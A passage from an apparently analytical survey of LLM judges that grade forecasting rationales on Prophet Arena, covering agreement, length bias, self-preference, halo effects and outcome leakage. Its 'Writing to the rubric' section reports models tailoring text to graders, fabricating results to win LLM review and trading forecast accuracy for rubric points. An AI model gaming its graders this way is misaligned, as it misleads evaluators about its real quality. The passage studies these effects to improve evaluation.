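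On a set of news summaries, the new rubric raised agreement between judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two graders. The control produced almost no improvement, so the gain depended on which clauses were rewritten. Agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, did not detectably change (estimated change −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

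This probably happens because a clarified clause makes all the judges follow the reading of the model that rewrote it. People may read the clause differently. If someone defined "articles" on Prophet Arena as opinion pieces, judges would probably agree more often about whether a forecaster relied on weak sources. But if an experienced forecaster would trust some of those opinion pieces, the judges would agree on the wrong score. The same applies to any improved anchor for uncertainty or synthesis, so its author should check that judges using it agree with people as well as with each other.

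Another option is to change the judge's output. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked an LLM which of seven guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws, each part of a research plan violated. A part passed only if the LLM listed no violations. In their early experiments, this produced better-grounded scores than asking directly for a number or a verdict. Experts also reviewed the rubrics and approved 84% of the criteria. Yang and colleagues could similarly ask experienced forecasters whether a rationale needs explicit numerical weights to deserve a 5.

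### When a panel of judges helps

A panel of several judges reduces some errors but not others. Suppose each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. With J judges, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own}}}{J}$$

Adding judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If every judge gives too much credit for numerical weights, a panel of fifty will too. Mukherjee and colleagues found that as they added judges, the panel's scores moved towards what the judges had in common rather than towards the human scores.

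Panels work better when judges miss different things. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty steps in long solutions to competition maths problems, where human experts had already marked the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it reported an error, but it found only 62.5% of them. If three judges each found 60% of the errors independently, together they would find

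$$1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$$

Judges on a panel would also raise more false alarms, so the panel has to decide which reported errors are real. In one version of the method, each judge lists the errors it finds, and another model checks and merges the lists. In the other, the judges debate under a moderator that has no access to the problem or the solution.

The panel consisted of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On a measure that balances finding errors against false alarms, it beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus. The benefit did not depend on having different models, since separate runs of one model can catch different errors. However, GPT-5.4 alone did slightly better than the panel, scoring 83.9 out of 100. The panel's score was about 81.5, based on a 12-point lead over the weakest of the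 three models it beat, which scored 69.5.

For forecasts, a panel is most likely to help with the evidence score, because one judge can easily miss an important fact in the sources. It could also help spot arithmetic errors and probabilities that don't follow from the stated weights. It is less likely to help decide whether the weights are sensible, because there is no marked list of errors to find and the judges may well make the same judgments.

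### What a sound validation would report

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 human graders marked the same 15 German law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. An LLM judge could therefore differ from one of these graders by several points and still be as good as another grader.

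For their own validation, they collected three blind human reviews of each of 45 legal solutions to measure how much people differed. They then tested six LLM judges. Their main judge had a correlation of 0.76 with the human grades and a kappa of 0.60. They also tested whether a judge could replace one of the human reviewers, which required it to differ from the others no more than a person would. Two judges from different companies passed this test on solutions written by people. Every trace on Prophet Arena comes from a model, so a similar test there would have to use model-written traces.

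A good validation of Prophet Arena's judge would have at least three people grade each trace independently, and would report for each dimension:

- how often people and the judge gave each score, and whether the judge was more lenient or harsher
- a weighted kappa, with its margin of error, between two people and between a person and the judge
- how a judge that always gave the most common score would have done on the same traces
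- whether people and the judge put the models in the same order
- how much the scores change when the judge grades one dimension at a time

A sample of 170 traces is enough to distinguish a useful judge from one that gives every trace a 4, which would have a kappa of 0. If people and the judge agree 60% of the time and chance would produce 40%, kappa is 0.33, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way.

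Yang and colleagues could do some of this without new grading, because they already have a human score and a judge score for each of the 170 traces on each dimension. They could calculate kappa, whether the judge tends to score higher or lower than the human, and how closely a judge that gave every trace the same score would match the human scores. They could also report how well the human graders agreed with each other, if more than one person graded any of the traces.

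## What can move a judge's score when the reasoning is no better

A judge that agrees closely with people can still reward the wrong things, because people do too. In the ACE tournament, forecasters rated longer rationales much higher, although the accompanying forecasts were no more accurate.

### Length and polish

Across 5,190 rated rationales, Karvetski and colleagues found that length had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human rating and −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. They measured length by the square root of the word count, so going from 25 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 225. When they predicted the ratings from length and fifty reasoning patterns together, length had the largest weight, so raters weren't just responding to the extra facts and analysis in longer texts.

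The raters were scoring usefulness, and a long rationale can help another forecaster by raising points she had missed, even if its author's own forecast is poor. The ratings are misleading only if someone treats them as a guide to accuracy.

Whether LLM judges share this preference seems to depend on the judge and the test. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 judges compared pairs of chatbot answers, and every judge had a length bias below 0.011, about a tenth of the effects reported in studies of 2023-era models. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found large biases in some judges when one answer was an expanded version of the other. Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer answer, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. A Claude judge slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all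 of them usually and correctly chose the longer one.

The Claude result is mildly reassuring for Prophet Arena, which also uses a Claude judge. But choosing between two chatbot answers is a different task from grading one forecast against anchors. A judge scoring evidence may rate a longer rationale as more complete, even if the extra text is repetition.

Researchers could test whether length alone raises a judge's scores by having a model double the length of some rationales without adding facts or arguments. The effect of polish is harder to test because smoother writing can also make the reasoning clearer, which may deserve some credit.

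A word limit would reduce the problem, but a forecaster with six relevant facts might have to leave out two and lose marks for evidence. Another option is to adjust scores statistically for length, but if careful reasoning takes more words, the adjustment would also remove some of the credit for being careful.

### Favouring the judge's own family

Claude Sonnet 4 also graded its own reasoning on Prophet Arena. It gave itself an average of 3.41 out of 5, which placed it eighth of the eleven model configurations from 2024 and 2025 that Yang and colleagues graded. That rank doesn't rule out self-preference, because a judge can overrate a weak model and still rank it low. The configurations ranked seventh and ninth averaged 3.48 and 2.83, so the judge could have added more than half a point to the score that Claude's reasoning deserved without changing its rank.

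To detect self-preference, one needs an independent standard for what the reasoning deserves. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming problems on which software tests had already established whether each solution worked. They counted how often a judge passed a solution on a test it had failed, and calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

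A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also calculated ratios for medical conversations, where the standard was a majority vote of five LLM judges:

| Judge | Programming | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's large ratio for programming comes from a small number of errors, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. The difficulty of spotting a strong model's mistakes doesn't fully explain the ratio, which was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups when Pombal and colleagues compared solutions of similar difficulty. On the medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the majority vote did, after allowing for how generous it was in general.

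Claude Sonnet 4.5, a close relative of Prophet Arena's judge, favoured itself on programming but not on the medical conversations. The medical result may understate its bias, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the five judges whose vote set the standard. Grading a forecast's reasoning is probably more like the medical task, because both require a lot of judgement. Neither result settles whether Prophet Arena's judge favours itself.

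Yang and colleagues could test it with the human grades they already have. If J is the judge's average score and H the average human score on the same traces, then

$$\text{self-preference} = (J_{\text{Claude}} - H_{\text{Claude}}) - (J_{\text{others}} - H_{\text{others}})$$

Subtracting the second bracket removes any general leniency. If about 15 of the 170 human-graded traces are from Claude, the margin of error on each dimension would be roughly ±0.4 points, so the test would detect a large bias but not one of 0.2 points.

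Without human grades, researchers can check whether a judge favours its own model family by comparing its scores with a control judge's. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for two small models that coach dental hygiene students. They measured how far each judge scored one model above the other, and counted a judge as biased only if this gap favoured its own family and differed from the control's by too much to be chance. No judge met this standard, but that does not show that none was biased.

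On Prophet Arena, Claude Sonnet 4 scored itself 0.07 points below Grok 4. Suppose a Gemini judge, which is related to neither, scored Claude 0.30 points below Grok 4 on the same traces. The 0.23-point difference between the two gaps would suggest self-preference. It could also mean that the Claude judge gives more weight to something Claude does well, so human grades remain the better test.

The usual remedy for self-preference is a panel of judges from several companies. Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Another remedy is to ignore each judge's scores for its own model family. But if the Claude judge is the strictest on the panel, leaving it out only when grading Claude's reasoning would raise Claude's score. Researchers can avoid this by first calculating each judge's average score across the models that every judge grades, then subtracting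 that average from all the judge's scores.

### Spillover between the five scores

People who form a good impression of someone tend to rate them highly on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge may do the same with a rationale. An impressive calculation could raise the score for sources, even if the sources are poor.

Across the eleven configurations on Prophet Arena, the average scores for sources and evidence have a correlation of 0.96. This doesn't establish a halo effect, because a model that is good at one may also be good at the other. More reasoning raised GPT-5's synthesis score but not its source score, which is some evidence against a strong halo effect. If the judge were mainly scoring its overall impression, the source score should have risen too.

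*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in essay grading by removing the part of the correlation that reflects real differences between essays. For twelve LLM judges, the remaining correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. This is hard to compare with human raters because the result depends heavily on the statistical method. The same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

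Researchers could get a clearer answer for forecasts by keeping a rationale the same and replacing its probabilities with ones that don't fit. The mapping score should fall, but any fall in the scores for sources and evidence would be spillover, because the sources and evidence haven't changed.

When a judge writes five scores in one answer, each score can influence the ones after it. Grading each dimension in a separate call prevents this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main experiments, partly to avoid halo effects. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which grades answers to questions about research papers, found that separate grading stopped one anomalous score from affecting the others.

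But separate calls can make the scores less accurate. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing LLM judges in several languages, separate calls lowered the average accuracy score of twelve judges by 3.0 points when the judges had to explain their verdicts. Without explanations, the difference was 0.2 points. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to excuse failures in its own output.

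A likely reason is that the other dimensions help a judge understand what the current one excludes. A judge that sees only the anchors for evidence may take marks off for a missing calculation that belongs under synthesis. GPT-4o had a similar problem when it checked rationales for one reasoning pattern at a time, and it reported errors in almost all of them.

One compromise would be to show the judge all five sets of anchors but ask for only one score per call. This would keep the context and stop earlier scores from influencing later ones, although an overall impression of the text could still affect each score. An easier check is to reorder the dimensions. If the uncertainty score changes depending on whether it comes first or last, the scores are affecting each other.

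### Knowing how the event turned out

A judge with access to the outcome may end up grading luck instead of reasoning. For example, GPT-4o wrote in its rationale for the Real Madrid match that the team's problems made a draw slightly more likely. The match was drawn, so the judge might rate this as perceptive, but it might have rated the same sentence as timid if Real Madrid had won.

A language model can have learned an outcome from its training data. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the number one song in the US in July 2023, it answered that Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" had displaced Morgan Wallen's "Last Night", and gave a figure for the song's streams. Such a model might not fairly grade a rationale that had favoured "Last Night".

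The main safeguard is to use a judge whose training data ends before the event. Claude Sonnet 4 met this condition because it came out before the Real Madrid match, but it would still need to have no web access and nothing about the outcome in its prompt.

The ACE questions that Karvetski and colleagues used had all closed years before October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends. The model could have remembered many of the outcomes and given better scores to rationales that turned out to be right. They therefore tested their method in a second study, with 24 questions that resolved in summer 2025. They kept the weights estimated from the ACE data and had GPT-4o score the new rationales.

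The correlation between the composite score and the accuracy of single forecasts was 0.16 in the new study and 0.19 in ACE. Remembered outcomes therefore can't explain most of the original result. They may explain some of the drop, but so might the different questions, forecasters and format. Neither correlation measures how much a judge's score would change if the judge knew the outcome.

Researchers could measure that directly by having a judge score the same rationale three times, with no outcome given, with a note that the forecast was right, and with a note that it was wrong. The gap between the last two scores would show how much the reported outcome changes the score. Repeating the experiment with an instruction to ignore the outcome would show whether the instruction narrows the gap, and by how much.

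A judge can have information about an outcome even if its training cutoff is before the event resolves, because developers may add newer material after the main training run and some events are nearly settled before they officially resolve. Even without that information, a judge may give higher scores to forecasts that match its own expectations.

Replacing the judge can remove the protection. If someone regraded Prophet Arena's 2025 forecasts with a model trained in late 2026, that model might have learned the results in training. To compare old and new forecasters with a newer judge, a benchmark should therefore collect new forecasts, or at least check how many of the old outcomes the judge can recall.

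### Writing to the rubric

Forecasters can also raise their grades by including the features that the rubric rewards. Prophet Arena's rubric rewards numerical weights, specific uncertainties and visible steps leading to the probability. A model can write all of these after it has settled on a forecast.

Revising text for an LLM reader can raise its scores in at least one setting. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, studied LLM reviews of papers submitted to a language-processing conference. An LLM reviewed a paper in one call and an LLM revised it in response in another, and the cycle repeated up to ten times. The instructions for revising ranged from making only cosmetic changes to getting the paper accepted by any means, including fabricating results. In some scenarios, the overall score rose significantly for up to 35% of papers.

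This is a maximum, which means many papers did not gain even in the most favourable case. Some of the revised papers may also have been clearer. But a reviewer can't determine from the text alone whether a new result came from an experiment, just as a forecasting judge can't determine whether a stated weight of 40% affected the forecast.

Training on rubric scores can have a stronger effect, because it rewards whatever raises the score, and does so thousands of times. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to solve maths problems. With an ordinary rubric reward, 48.1% of the solutions to one set of competition problems got stuck in repeated self-correction, often without finishing. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the rubric, which gave credit for visible effort such as checking earlier steps.

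As a remedy, they rewarded each reasoning step separately and kept the rubric reward apart from the reward for a correct answer. Looping fell but still occurred in 26.5% of solutions. For the smaller of two models, average accuracy was 3.57 percentage points higher than with the ordinary rubric reward.

These studies don't show that forecasters do the same thing. On Prophet Arena, the scaffolding prompt made models write out their reasoning and barely changed their accuracy, but Yang and colleagues did not report how much it raised the models' grades. A model told to state weights would probably gain points for synthesis, and one trained on the rubric would probably learn to invent weights.

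Researchers could easily test this by giving a model the rubric and its own finished forecast, then asking it to rewrite the rationale for the highest possible grade without changing any probability. The Brier score would not change, so any gain in the grade would come from the writing alone. An average gain close to a full point would be as large as GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on synthesis.

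Keeping the rubric secret would only partly prevent deliberate tailoring. Models can still predict that graders will reward numbers and caveats, and a model trained on the scores can learn the rubric without seeing it.

Rewarding accuracy as well doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a model's reward is its Brier score with the sign reversed, plus 0.025 for each point on mapping. Its honest forecast is 63%, but 70% follows more neatly from its stated weights and would earn one more point. If 63% is the true chance, then saying 70% changes its expected reward by

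$$0.025 - (0.70 - 0.63)^2 \approx 0.020$$

The model gains by giving the less accurate forecast. A bonus for sources wouldn't cause this problem, because it doesn't depend on the stated probability. But it could still distract from accuracy, since models differ little in accuracy. GPT-5's Brier score was only 0.035 better than Llama 4 Scout's, so if each rubric point counted for 0.025, an extra point and a half would outweigh the whole gap.

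## Whether better-graded reasoning goes with more accurate forecasts

A model rewarded for how well its reasoning is graded may give up some forecast accuracy to get better grades. This would matter less if well-graded reasoning usually came with accurate forecasts. Yang and colleagues think it does, at least for two of their five dimensions, synthesis and mapping. They think models now handle sources and evidence about equally well, so differences in accuracy come mainly from these two.

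### Grades and Brier scores on Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues published average grades and Brier scores for the same eleven configurations of 2024 and 2025 models, but did not report the correlation between the two. The correlations in this part of the section are new calculations from their averages.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. Rank the n models from best to worst by grade and again by Brier score, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. Then

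$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orderings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and opposite ones −1. Tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Model | Average grade | Brier score, all events | Rank by grade | Rank by Brier score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 3.88 | 0.184 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| o3 | 3.81 | 0.188 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 0.193 | 3.5 | 6 | 6.25 |
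| GPT-5 (medium) | 3.73 | 0.187 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 3.61 | 0.188 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 0.208 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.198 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

(The full results list GPT-5 once without a reasoning setting, which this table takes to be medium.) The squared differences add up to 24, so

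$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 24}{11 \times 120} \approx 0.89$$

Models with better grades clearly tended to forecast more accurately. But much of this correlation comes from the gap between the three lowest-graded models and the other eight, and without those three it falls to 0.74. The order of the eight by accuracy is uncertain because their Brier scores all lie between 0.184 and 0.197, each with a margin of error of about ±0.006. Three of the eight are GPT-5 at different settings.

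For the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, the correlation between reasoning grades and forecast accuracy is 0.7 on the full dataset and 0.9 on the 100-event sample that the grades come from. If grades were unrelated to accuracy, five models would still show a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time and at least 0.9 about 4% of the time.

The correlation of 0.89 leaves out DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Yang and colleagues ran it with the scaffolding prompt but did not include it in their table of grades. Its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst on Prophet Arena, and worse than answering 0.5 every time. Including it would lower the correlation to 0.76 if the judge had ranked its reasoning sixth of twelve, or raise it to 0.92 if the judge had ranked it last.

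### Whether synthesis and mapping matter most

The same calculation for each dimension gives a rough test of the claim that synthesis and mapping drive accuracy:

| Grade | Eleven models, all events | Eight best-graded models, all events | Five main models, 100-event sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 0.77 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Evidence | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Synthesis | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Mapping | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
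| Uncertainty | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Average of all five | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

On the full dataset, synthesis scores are the most closely related to accuracy, which supports half of the claim, but mapping scores do no better than source scores. On the 100-event sample, synthesis scores are the least closely related to accuracy, and source scores rank the five models in exactly the same order as their Brier scores. The judge graded the reasoning on these 100 events, so they should be the fairer comparison, but five models are too few to establish much.

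Yang and colleagues based their claim on how widely models' scores differ on synthesis and mapping, but a wide spread only shows that the rubric's anchors separate the models. If the rubric had a sixth dimension for tidy formatting, scores might differ even more on that, but this wouldn't show that formatting makes forecasts more accurate.

Better evidence that synthesis goes with accuracy comes from comparing GPT-5 at three reasoning settings, which holds the underlying model constant. As the setting rose, its synthesis score improved, and its Brier score improved from 0.188 to 0.187 to 0.184. That improvement is smaller than the margin of error on each Brier score, though, and extra reasoning could improve both the forecast and the write-up without one causing the other.

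### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash

Yang and colleagues illustrate their claim by comparing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models have the same evidence score, but GPT-5 scores 0.95 points higher on synthesis and 0.30 higher on mapping. Their Brier scores on the 100 graded events were nearly identical, at 0.165 for GPT-5 and 0.166 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Those Brier scores come from the default prompt, while the grades come from the scaffolding prompt. The prompt makes little difference, since scaffolding improved GPT-5's Brier score by 0.0012 and Gemini's by 0.0001, leaving a gap of about 0.002 between them.

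GPT-5 is probably still the better forecaster. It led Gemini by between 0.006 and 0.010 on the same 100 events when Yang and colleagues reworded the forecasting prompt in three ways, so the gap under the default prompt is unusually small. Its lead was 0.013 on the full dataset, and 0.029 on a set of 152 events with equal shares of sports, entertainment, politics and other topics. Good synthesis may matter more outside sports, but this can't be checked without separate grades for those events.

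The comparison between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with the claim that better-graded reasoning goes with more accurate forecasts, because it uses the full dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.87 points higher on synthesis and 1.08 points higher on mapping, yet the Brier scores were 0.197 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.198 for GPT-4o.

The gaps are this small partly because every model saw the market price, which was more accurate than nine of the eleven graded configurations. A model could forecast well by staying close to that price, even if its reasoning was poor. Grades might correlate more strongly with accuracy if the models forecast without seeing prices.

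### From whole models to single forecasts

Comparing models' average grades with their average accuracy can't show which rubric dimension matters, because a stronger model is likely to find better evidence, write clearer explanations and forecast more accurately. Grades for each of these qualities will then correlate with accuracy, even if the quality makes no difference to the forecast.

Nor can averages show whether a grade picks out the better of two forecasts. Suppose a judge gives higher grades to rationales about close matches, because there is more to discuss:

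| | Close match | Near-certain result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | Grade 4.5, Brier 0.24 | Grade 3.5, Brier 0.03 | Grade 4.0, Brier 0.135 |
| Weak model | Grade 3.5, Brier 0.26 | Grade 2.5, Brier 0.05 | Grade 3.0, Brier 0.155 |

The model with the higher average grade is more accurate. But across the four forecasts, higher grades are correlated with higher (worse) Brier scores, at 0.64. The forecasts with the highest grades are mostly for the hardest events.

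With eleven configurations and 100 events, Yang and colleagues should have about 1,100 graded forecasts, enough for a better test. For model m and event e, they could take each grade and each Brier score, x, and calculate

$$\tilde{x}_{me} = x_{me} - \bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_e + \bar{x}$$

This adjustment subtracts the model's average and the event's average, then adds back the overall average. If the adjusted grades still correlated with the adjusted Brier scores, that would mean a model forecasts better than usual when it reasons better than usual, after allowing for how hard the event is.

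### What reasoning patterns predict about human forecasts

For human forecasters, Karvetski and colleagues have tested single forecasts directly. They allowed for difficulty by comparing each forecast with a small crowd, the median of the previous eleven forecasts on the question:

$$BS_{\text{diff}} = BS_{\text{crowd}} - BS_{\text{forecaster}}$$

A positive value means the forecaster beat the crowd. A similar measure for whole seasons compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same questions.

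They then combined GPT-4o's scores for the reasoning patterns into one composite, with weights chosen to predict accuracy. To avoid testing the weights on the data used to choose them, they divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with weights fitted to the other four. They did the same for 122 measures from older text-analysis software. The last column below is a new calculation, which assumes that scores and accuracy follow a bell curve:

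| Method | What it predicts | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQM composite | 55,463 single forecasts | 0.19 | 56% |
| Older text methods | 55,463 single forecasts | 0.06 | 52% |
| EQM composite | 1,770 forecaster seasons | 0.51 | 67% |
| Older text methods | 1,770 forecaster seasons | 0.39 | 63% |

The composite is clearly better than the older methods but only slightly better than chance at choosing between two single forecasts. A more flexible statistical model raised the correlation for single forecasts from 0.19 to 0.22, so the simple weights probably lost little information. Scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, with correlations of 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters.

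A correlation of 0.19 is more respectable than it looks, because luck limits how well anything can predict a single outcome. Take Alice and Carol, the forecasters from an earlier example, who say 0.6 and 0.7 about events with a true chance of 0.6. If the crowd says 0.65, Alice beats it by 0.0025 on average, and Carol loses to it by 0.0075. But on a single event, chance moves either result by about 0.049 (one standard deviation). A flawless judge that always graded Alice higher would have a correlation with accuracy of about

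$$r \approx \frac{0.0100/2}{0.049} \approx 0.10$$

Averaging over a season removes much of this luck, which is the main reason that the forecaster correlations are higher.

### Better at finding weak forecasts than strong ones

To see where the composite was most useful, Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. The lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. After that, accuracy barely improved. They did the same for forecasters, and the gains within each third were:

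| Part of the range | Gain for single forecasts | Gain for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Middle third | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Highest third | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The two columns measure accuracy differently, so values can be compared only within a column. A low composite score is a good reason to distrust a forecast, but among forecasts with decent scores, a higher score is little evidence of greater accuracy. When forecasters are compared instead of individual forecasts, differences among the top scores are still informative.

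This also affects how useful the scores are for combining forecasts. For each question, Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts, kept the ten or twenty that ranked best on some indicator, and compared their mean or median with that of all thirty. Choosing forecasts by their own composite scores helped little, especially with the median, which already limits the influence of bad outliers. Choosing by the *forecaster's* composite score or past accuracy gave the clearest gains.

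### Reasoning scores against a track record

Karvetski and colleagues also compared the composite with other things one might know about a forecaster. They fitted the weights on one season and tested them on the next. Averaged over three pairs of seasons, the correlations with accuracy were:

| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy last season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
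| EQM composite | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Average number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text methods | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of rationale | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The composite predicts the accuracy of a single forecast slightly better than the forecaster's track record does. This makes sense because a rationale can show that the forecaster has misread a particular question, while a track record is the same for every forecast she makes. For ranking forecasters, the track record is much better.

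The composite's correlation of 0.55 for forecasters may also be slightly inflated by how many questions people answered. The accuracy measure in this test gave credit for answering more questions, and the model behind the composite included the number of questions as a predictor.

### Human readers as predictors

People might seem better placed than GPT-4o to recognise a good forecast from its rationale. Karvetski and colleagues compared the composite with average human ratings in two datasets, the ACE tournament and a later study of how teams forecast:

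| Dataset | Level | EQM composite | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 5,190 single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| ACE | 141 forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later study | 42,809 single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later study | 2,221 forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In ACE, the composite was far better than the raters for single forecasts, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to them. Unlike GPT-4o, the raters didn't see the probability, so they couldn't check whether it matched the rationale. The composite also had an advantage because its weights came from earlier seasons of the same tournament.

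In the later study, which reused the ACE weights, people forecast a range of values for a quantity instead of a probability. This time, human ratings did slightly better than the composite for single forecasts. They also distinguished among the better forecasts, which the composite mostly failed to do.

It isn't clear why people did so much better in the later study. ACE raters used a training checklist to judge how useful a rationale was, while raters in the later study judged how much it helped them update their own forecasts. The later study's question may be better, but the study did not test that separately.

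For forecasters, the composite did better in both datasets, but its lead in ACE, which had only 141 forecasters, could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Including forecasters with fewer rated rationales made the lead clearer.

Someone with both kinds of score should use both. In the later study, the composite and the human ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with each other for single forecasts. The best weighted combination would therefore have a correlation with accuracy of

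$$R = \sqrt{\frac{0.16^2 + 0.19^2 - 2(0.16)(0.19)(0.26)}{1 - 0.26^2}} \approx 0.22$$

This is a new calculation from the published correlations, and the gain over human ratings alone is small.

### What carries over to language models

The human results show that an LLM can extract information about accuracy from written reasoning, and that the information isn't specific to one tournament. They don't show that Prophet Arena's grades contain such information.

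The most important difference is that Karvetski and colleagues chose their weights to predict accuracy, while Prophet Arena's average gives each dimension the same weight and nobody fitted its anchors to outcomes. A rubric can contain good advice but weight it badly. The ACE raters also used a sensible checklist, and their ratings had a correlation of just 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

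The human rationales were also mostly short, and many of the weakest relied on gut feeling or contradicted their own forecast. Language models rarely write like that. If the composite is useful mainly because it identifies such rationales, it may be of little use on a set of fluent, well-organised ones. Some of the patterns, such as agreeing with a teammate, are specific to team tournaments and have no equivalent for a model working alone.

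Even among people, a correlation doesn't mean that improving the reasoning would improve the forecast. In ACE, organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts, even after adjusting for their longer rationales. They were not significantly more accurate, but the groups were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

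### Evidence from models' own reasoning

Some studies from 2026 come closer to the question by examining reasoning written by language models. In the most relevant, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases, using prompts that gave more or less guidance on good legal reasoning. A prompt written by experts produced more comprehensive reasoning than the other prompts, but the predictions were no more accurate.

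This resembles the scaffolding result on Prophet Arena, where a prompt for detailed reasoning barely changed the Brier scores. In both cases, the reasoning looked better but the forecasts didn't improve. The legal study was small, covered one model, and found the analyses complete in structure but shallow in substance, so deeper reasoning might have helped more.

The *TimeOmni-o1* study found a positive relationship on a different task. Its model answered questions about patterns in data over time, and GPT-5.4 graded the model's reasoning from 1 to 5. The average grade was 4.90 for right answers and 4.43 for wrong ones, and right answers had the higher average in all twelve subject areas. But a capable judge may be able to work out the answers to these questions itself, and could then mark down reasoning just because it led to a wrong answer. It can't do this when grading a forecast before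 the event, because the outcome isn't known yet.

*WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, scores the outcome, the evidence and the reasoning separately, which would allow researchers to check how closely they are related. For the reasoning score, the agent lays out the events it expects to matter as a graph. After the question resolves, the benchmark compares this with a second graph, built in hindsight, and calculates

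$$\text{key-event recall} = \frac{\text{important events that the agent included}}{\text{important events in the hindsight graph}}$$

Scoring reasoning against what happened is more objective than asking a judge whether the reasoning seems good. But an agent that gave sensible weight to a likely strike would get no credit for that if the unions settled. A correlation between this score and forecast accuracy would be hard to interpret, because both depend on what happened.

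*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) uses an approach closer to the EQMs. An LLM reads a forecasting model's reasoning traces from before and after fine-tuning and marks whether each one clearly uses a base rate, a statistical model or another listed technique. Comparing the averages can show whether fine-tuning changed how the forecasting model reasons. Testing whether base rates improve accuracy would also require comparing forecasts that use them with forecasts on the same questions that don't.

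There may also be a limit to what any grade of written reasoning can predict. Sarfati and colleagues found that their forecasting model's answer was mostly set before it began to reason. They measured how much the model's immediate answers varied and had it skip the reasoning when they varied little, which cut the text it generated by 30% to 47% with no loss of accuracy. This variation is useful information about the forecast, but a judge reading one rationale can't see it.

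### Rewarding reasoning in training

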